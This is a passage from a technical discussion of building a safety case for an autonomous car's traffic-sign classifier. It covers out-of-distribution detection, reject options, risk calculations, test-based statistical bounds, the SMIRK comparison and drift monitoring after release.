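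The most serious challenge to the requirements is that they may leave out something people expect the car to do. Hodge and colleagues call this a semantic gap between intended and specified functionality, and warn that it makes OOD inputs more likely in operation. For example, the specification for our car lists 43 types of fixed sign, but a human driver would also obey a stop sign held by a school-crossing attendant. Testing against the specification would not reveal that omission. Developers can look for such gaps in accident reports and recorded drives before release, and treat unexplained rejections after release as possible signs of missing requirements.

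For familiar signs, Hawkins requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines how well the software finds, labels and positions signs. Better positioning might therefore make up for missed signs, so Hawkins asks developers to justify that 0.90 satisfies each of the vehicle's original requirements. When the software has a reject option, it's safer to count correct stop-sign readings directly.

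Hawkins also has people outside the development team build the verification set and adds difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Under the fog standard, the software should spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. In one test, the selected model scored above 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. This result supports the claim only if simulated haze resembles real fog and someone has worked out what visibility a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to.

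The number of possible conditions is a harder problem. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 sign types. Some combinations can't occur, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images. Most combinations therefore have few test images or none, so developers have to assume that results carry over from one combination to another. They can test that assumption by predicting the results for some untested combinations and then collecting images to check the predictions.

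Testing cannot fully support the claim about unknown signs, because the car may later meet one unlike any the developers collected. The best answer is to narrow the claim and give measured rates only for the kinds of unknown sign that the developers tested. The reserved share of the permissible risk, and checks that don't depend on recognising the sign, have to cover the rest. The developers also have to test the exact weights that will go into the car, because detectors vary between training runs.

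A critic could argue that the fallback after a rejection is more dangerous than the error it prevents. The runway monitors rejected about four images in ten, and only about a quarter of those rejections prevented an error. The car's developers therefore need to test the complete response, from the camera image to the brakes, with vehicles following behind. The tests should include long runs of rejections, as fog or a dirty lens would cause.

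### Whether the measures work as a combination

Developers can find out what each measure contributes by testing the system with neither, with each alone and with both. The table uses the earlier illustrative mix of 900 familiar and 100 unknown signs, and its figures for the reject class are also illustrative.

| Version | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 873 | 127 | 0 |
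| With reject class | 845 | 50 | 105 |
| With detector | 838 | 37 | 125 |
| With both | 818 | 32 | 150 |

Of the classifier's 127 wrong labels, the reject class alone removes 77 and the detector alone removes 90. Together they remove 95, because they catch many of the same errors. Adding the detector to a car that already has the reject class removes 18 more wrong labels but also discards 27 correct readings. Adding the reject class to a car that already has the detector removes only five more wrong labels and discards 20 correct readings, which may not be worth it.

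This test measures overlap only on the inputs it contains. Both measures could fail on a whole type of sign that is missing from the test if the failures share a cause, such as a network that gives a foreign sign the same features as a familiar one. The developers should therefore look at which errors get past both measures as well as how many. If most of the 32 remaining wrong labels involve one kind of unknown, a map check or more reject examples of that kind may help more than a better detector.

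### Comparison with the SMIRK safety case

SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency braking system described earlier, has a complete safety case, which its developers published with the software under an open-source licence. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that builds a safety argument in six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the model. SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, which should reconstruct pedestrians more accurately than other objects.

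| | SMIRK | Traffic-sign car |
|---|---|---|
| Main error the detector should prevent | Braking for something that isn't a pedestrian | Acting on a wrong sign |
| Response to a rejection | Do not brake; the driver remains in charge | Slow down and look again |
| Unknown objects in the tests | Five simple shapes | Foreign signs, advertising boards, pictures on lorries, damaged images |
| Test environment | Simulator | Recorded drives and trials with vehicles |

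SMIRK's fallback leaves the driver in charge, so its developers can argue that it is safe more easily than if nobody were driving. But when SMIRK wrongly rejects a pedestrian, it doesn't provide the protection it was meant to, so the argument depends on the driver paying attention.

Their case also covers only the machine-learning component, in a deliberately minimal operational design domain. That restriction makes a complete argument possible, because the developers can vary most of the relevant conditions in the simulator, but the results are evidence only about simulated cameras and pedestrians. The same detector could reject too many real pedestrians if their clothing is harder to reconstruct. Hodge and colleagues also note that scoring by reconstruction error is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution, and report that combining it with a Mahalanobis distance can help.

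The published case is most useful as an example of how to connect requirements, data, tests and arguments. A reader can trace the requirement to reject strange objects back to the hazard of ghost braking and forward to the tests with shapes. The car's developers could copy that structure but would need new evidence for almost every claim.

### Adding up the risk

A simple sum shows how much the detector contributes to the result. Let q be the share of inputs that are OOD, a the share of those that the system accepts, and h the share of accepted OOD inputs that lead to a hazardous label. For familiar inputs, let c be the share accepted and e the share of accepted ones with a wrong label. Then

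risk per input = q × a × h + (1 − q) × c × e

As an illustration, suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, the system accepts 40% of them, and half of those get a hazardous label. The first term is 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2%. If the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs and gets 1% of those wrong, the second term is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.94%. The total is about 1.14%.

| Case | From OOD inputs | From familiar inputs | Total |
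|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20% | 0.94% | 1.14% |
| The system accepts 20% of OOD inputs | 0.10% | 0.94% | 1.04% |
| The system accepts no OOD inputs | 0 | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| Half as many errors on accepted familiar inputs | 0.20% | 0.47% | 0.67% |
| 10% of inputs are OOD | 2.00% | 0.86% | 2.86% |

Halving the false acceptance rate would be a major advance in detection research, but it would lower the total by only about 9%. Even a perfect detector would leave more than four-fifths of the total. Halving the errors on familiar signs would lower it by 41%. The developers could do this by improving the classifier or adding a monitor that catches misread signs.

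The sum slightly understates the detector's benefit, because the first term counts only hazardous labels while the second counts every wrong label. If half of the wrong labels on familiar signs are harmless too, the second term falls to 0.47% and the total to 0.67%. A perfect detector would then remove 30% of the risk, which makes it more worthwhile, but familiar signs would still cause most of the risk.

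The conclusion also depends on q. With the original figures, OOD inputs cause more than half of the risk once they exceed about 4.5% of all inputs. A car that crosses a border could easily exceed that share, and the detector would then matter more than the classifier's accuracy on familiar signs. The range of q that the argument covers should therefore be stated, and the car needs a fallback for when q is outside that range.

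Rejections have risks of their own. The system in this example rejects 5.55% of all inputs (4.95% familiar signs and 0.6% OOD). If it accepted everything, and the error rate on familiar signs stayed at 1%, the risk would be 1.49%. The detector therefore lowers the risk by 0.35 percentage points. It makes the car safer only if fewer than about one rejection in 16 causes a hazard of similar severity.

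These rates are all per input. Even if each sign were only one input, a total of 1.14% would mean two or three wrong labels on a 50 km trip past 200 signs, which is far too many if the car acted on every one. The safety argument also has to include the effect of reading each sign in several frames and checking it against a map, and evidence that those steps fail independently.

### What a test without misses can prove

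Some of the numbers in the sum come from tests in which nothing went wrong. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. With 300 tests and no misses, the limit is about 1%.

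To support the illustrative allowance of one missed stop sign in 500, or 0.2%, the car would have to approach 1,500 stop signs without missing any. Even a car that misses only one sign in 1,000, half the allowance, would pass this test only 22% of the time. Allowing one miss in the test raises the number of approaches needed to about 2,400.

As with calibration examples, repeated frames of one sign do not count as independent tests. Checking the limit on rejecting familiar signs separately for every type therefore takes many signs. To show that the detector rejects no more than 1% of each type, testers need at least 300 different physical signs per type, or 12,900 altogether, even if the detector rejects none of them. Some warning signs are too rare for this. Hawkins merges the rare warnings about particular kinds of wildlife into one class to balance the training data, which would also make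 them easier to test.

If a requirement allows some misses, the measured miss rate has to be below the limit. Suppose the detector must reject at least 80% of signs from a foreign country, and the developers have 200 independent examples. If it accepts 40 of them, the measured false acceptance rate is 20%, but the true rate could be about 25%. To be 95% confident of meeting the requirement, the detector can accept no more than 30.

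The bound applies only to the kind of outlier in the sample. Rejecting 300 signs from one country gives no bound on how often the detector accepts advertising boards. If the sample instead contains 60 examples each of five kinds, with no false acceptances, the limit for each kind is about 5%. The 1% limit for the whole set holds on the road only if those five kinds occur there in the same proportions and no other kinds occur.

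Developers might instead treat each kind of unknown as a single test. If the detector passes on all five kinds, the same formula gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%, so even if future kinds came from the same source as these five, the detector might fail on almost half of them. SMIRK's developers kept two shapes for final verification, which gives a limit of 78%. Adding more kinds helps more than adding thousands of images of the same kinds, but no realistic number of kinds would bring the limit down to 1%.

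### Why an accurate detector is not proof of safety

Hodge and colleagues warn that some researchers use a detector's accuracy or recall (the share of OOD inputs it catches) to measure how safely the system will operate. This equates "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". They add that performing correctly 99% of the time does not guarantee safety, since the remaining 1% can cause serious hazards.

An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous, and the misread 30 sign shows that a familiar one can be. A new type of parking sign, for example, may be harmless to a moving car even if the detector misses it. Hodge and colleagues point out that autonomous systems can operate safely in unknown situations. A change in the data can also be beneficial, as when a medical system's training set is deliberately given extra examples from a minority group. They add that the safety case assumes a particular operational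 domain, so it gives no guarantee in unfamiliar conditions.

The review also criticises research that considers only the machine-learning component. A missed unknown could lead to a wrong label that the map check removes, or to full braking on a motorway, and a detector's AUROC is the same in both cases. The risk sum has the same limitation until it includes the vehicle's response. Detector tests provide only a and part of c. Developers have to get q from driving data, e from testing the classifier, and h from an analysis of what the car does with each wrong label.

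Hodge and colleagues still consider OOD detection vital for systems operating in the open world, and they suggest including its accuracy and frequency among the release criteria. This is consistent with their warning, provided the developers first use the hazards to decide how accurate the detector needs to be.

### Keeping the argument valid after release

Roads change after testing ends, and each change can undermine an assumption in the safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on operation that covers field data, regular re-evaluation of the argument, and retraining followed by new validation and approval. Hodge and colleagues want the system to log any violation of its requirements that would invalidate the safety case.

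For each rejection, the car should store the image, the detector's score, the classifier's label, the software version, the driving conditions and what the fallback did. Reviewers can then sort the rejections into unknown signs, familiar signs and damaged images, and use the counts to update the estimates in the risk sum. If the argument assumed that 1% of inputs were OOD and the reviewers find 3%, the developers need to recalculate the risk even if no accident has occurred.

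Hodge and colleagues give examples of a sudden change, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works, and a slow one, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot. A car needs to respond to a sudden change within seconds. Slow drift may be visible only in data collected from many cars over weeks or months, because each image alone looks almost normal.

One way to detect drift is a control chart, which shows when a rate leaves its usual range. Suppose a group of cars passes 100,000 signs a week and normally rejects 1,500 of them. If rejections were independent, the standard deviation would be about 38, so limits at three standard deviations would be roughly 1,385 and 1,615. A new sign design then appears 200 times a week. If the detector rejects 80% of these signs, weekly rejections rise to about 1,660, which is above the limit. (Real rejections come in clusters, so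 the limits would have to be wider.)

If the detector rejects only 20% of the new signs, the total is about 1,540, well within the chart's limits, even though the cars now accept 160 wrong labels a week. The worse the detector is at rejecting a new sign, the less likely the rejection rate is to reveal it. Reviewers who check a random sample of 1,000 accepted images a week would still have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one of the new signs.

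The developers can also compare the whole distribution of scores with an earlier period. Hodge and colleagues mention the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for this, which finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of scores were below 5 last spring and 58% are below 5 now, the difference at that point is 12 percentage points. With 1,000 independent scores from each period, a difference above about 6 points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With millions of scores, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the developers should decide how large a difference is worth investigating.

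Once the reviewers have found a new sign design, the developers may add it to the known classes, which brings the classifier to 44 sign types. The car now has to read this sign, so the developers have to remove any pictures of it from the old reject set before retraining. They then refit the detector and, as after any update, reset the thresholds and repeat the tests on every sign type.

The developers also need new test images to replace any that influenced the retraining. According to Hodge and colleagues, a shift in the data can require going back to the specification and changing the ODD and the safety case. For example, if the new sign is common only in a neighbouring country, the developers could leave the classifier unchanged and have the car use its fallback at the border.

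Before approving the update, the developers can run the new version in the cars without letting it control them, and compare its labels and rejections with those of the old version. The disagreements show reviewers where the update changed the classifier's output. This comparison would not reveal a sign that both versions misread in the same way, so the random checks of accepted images have to continue after the update.
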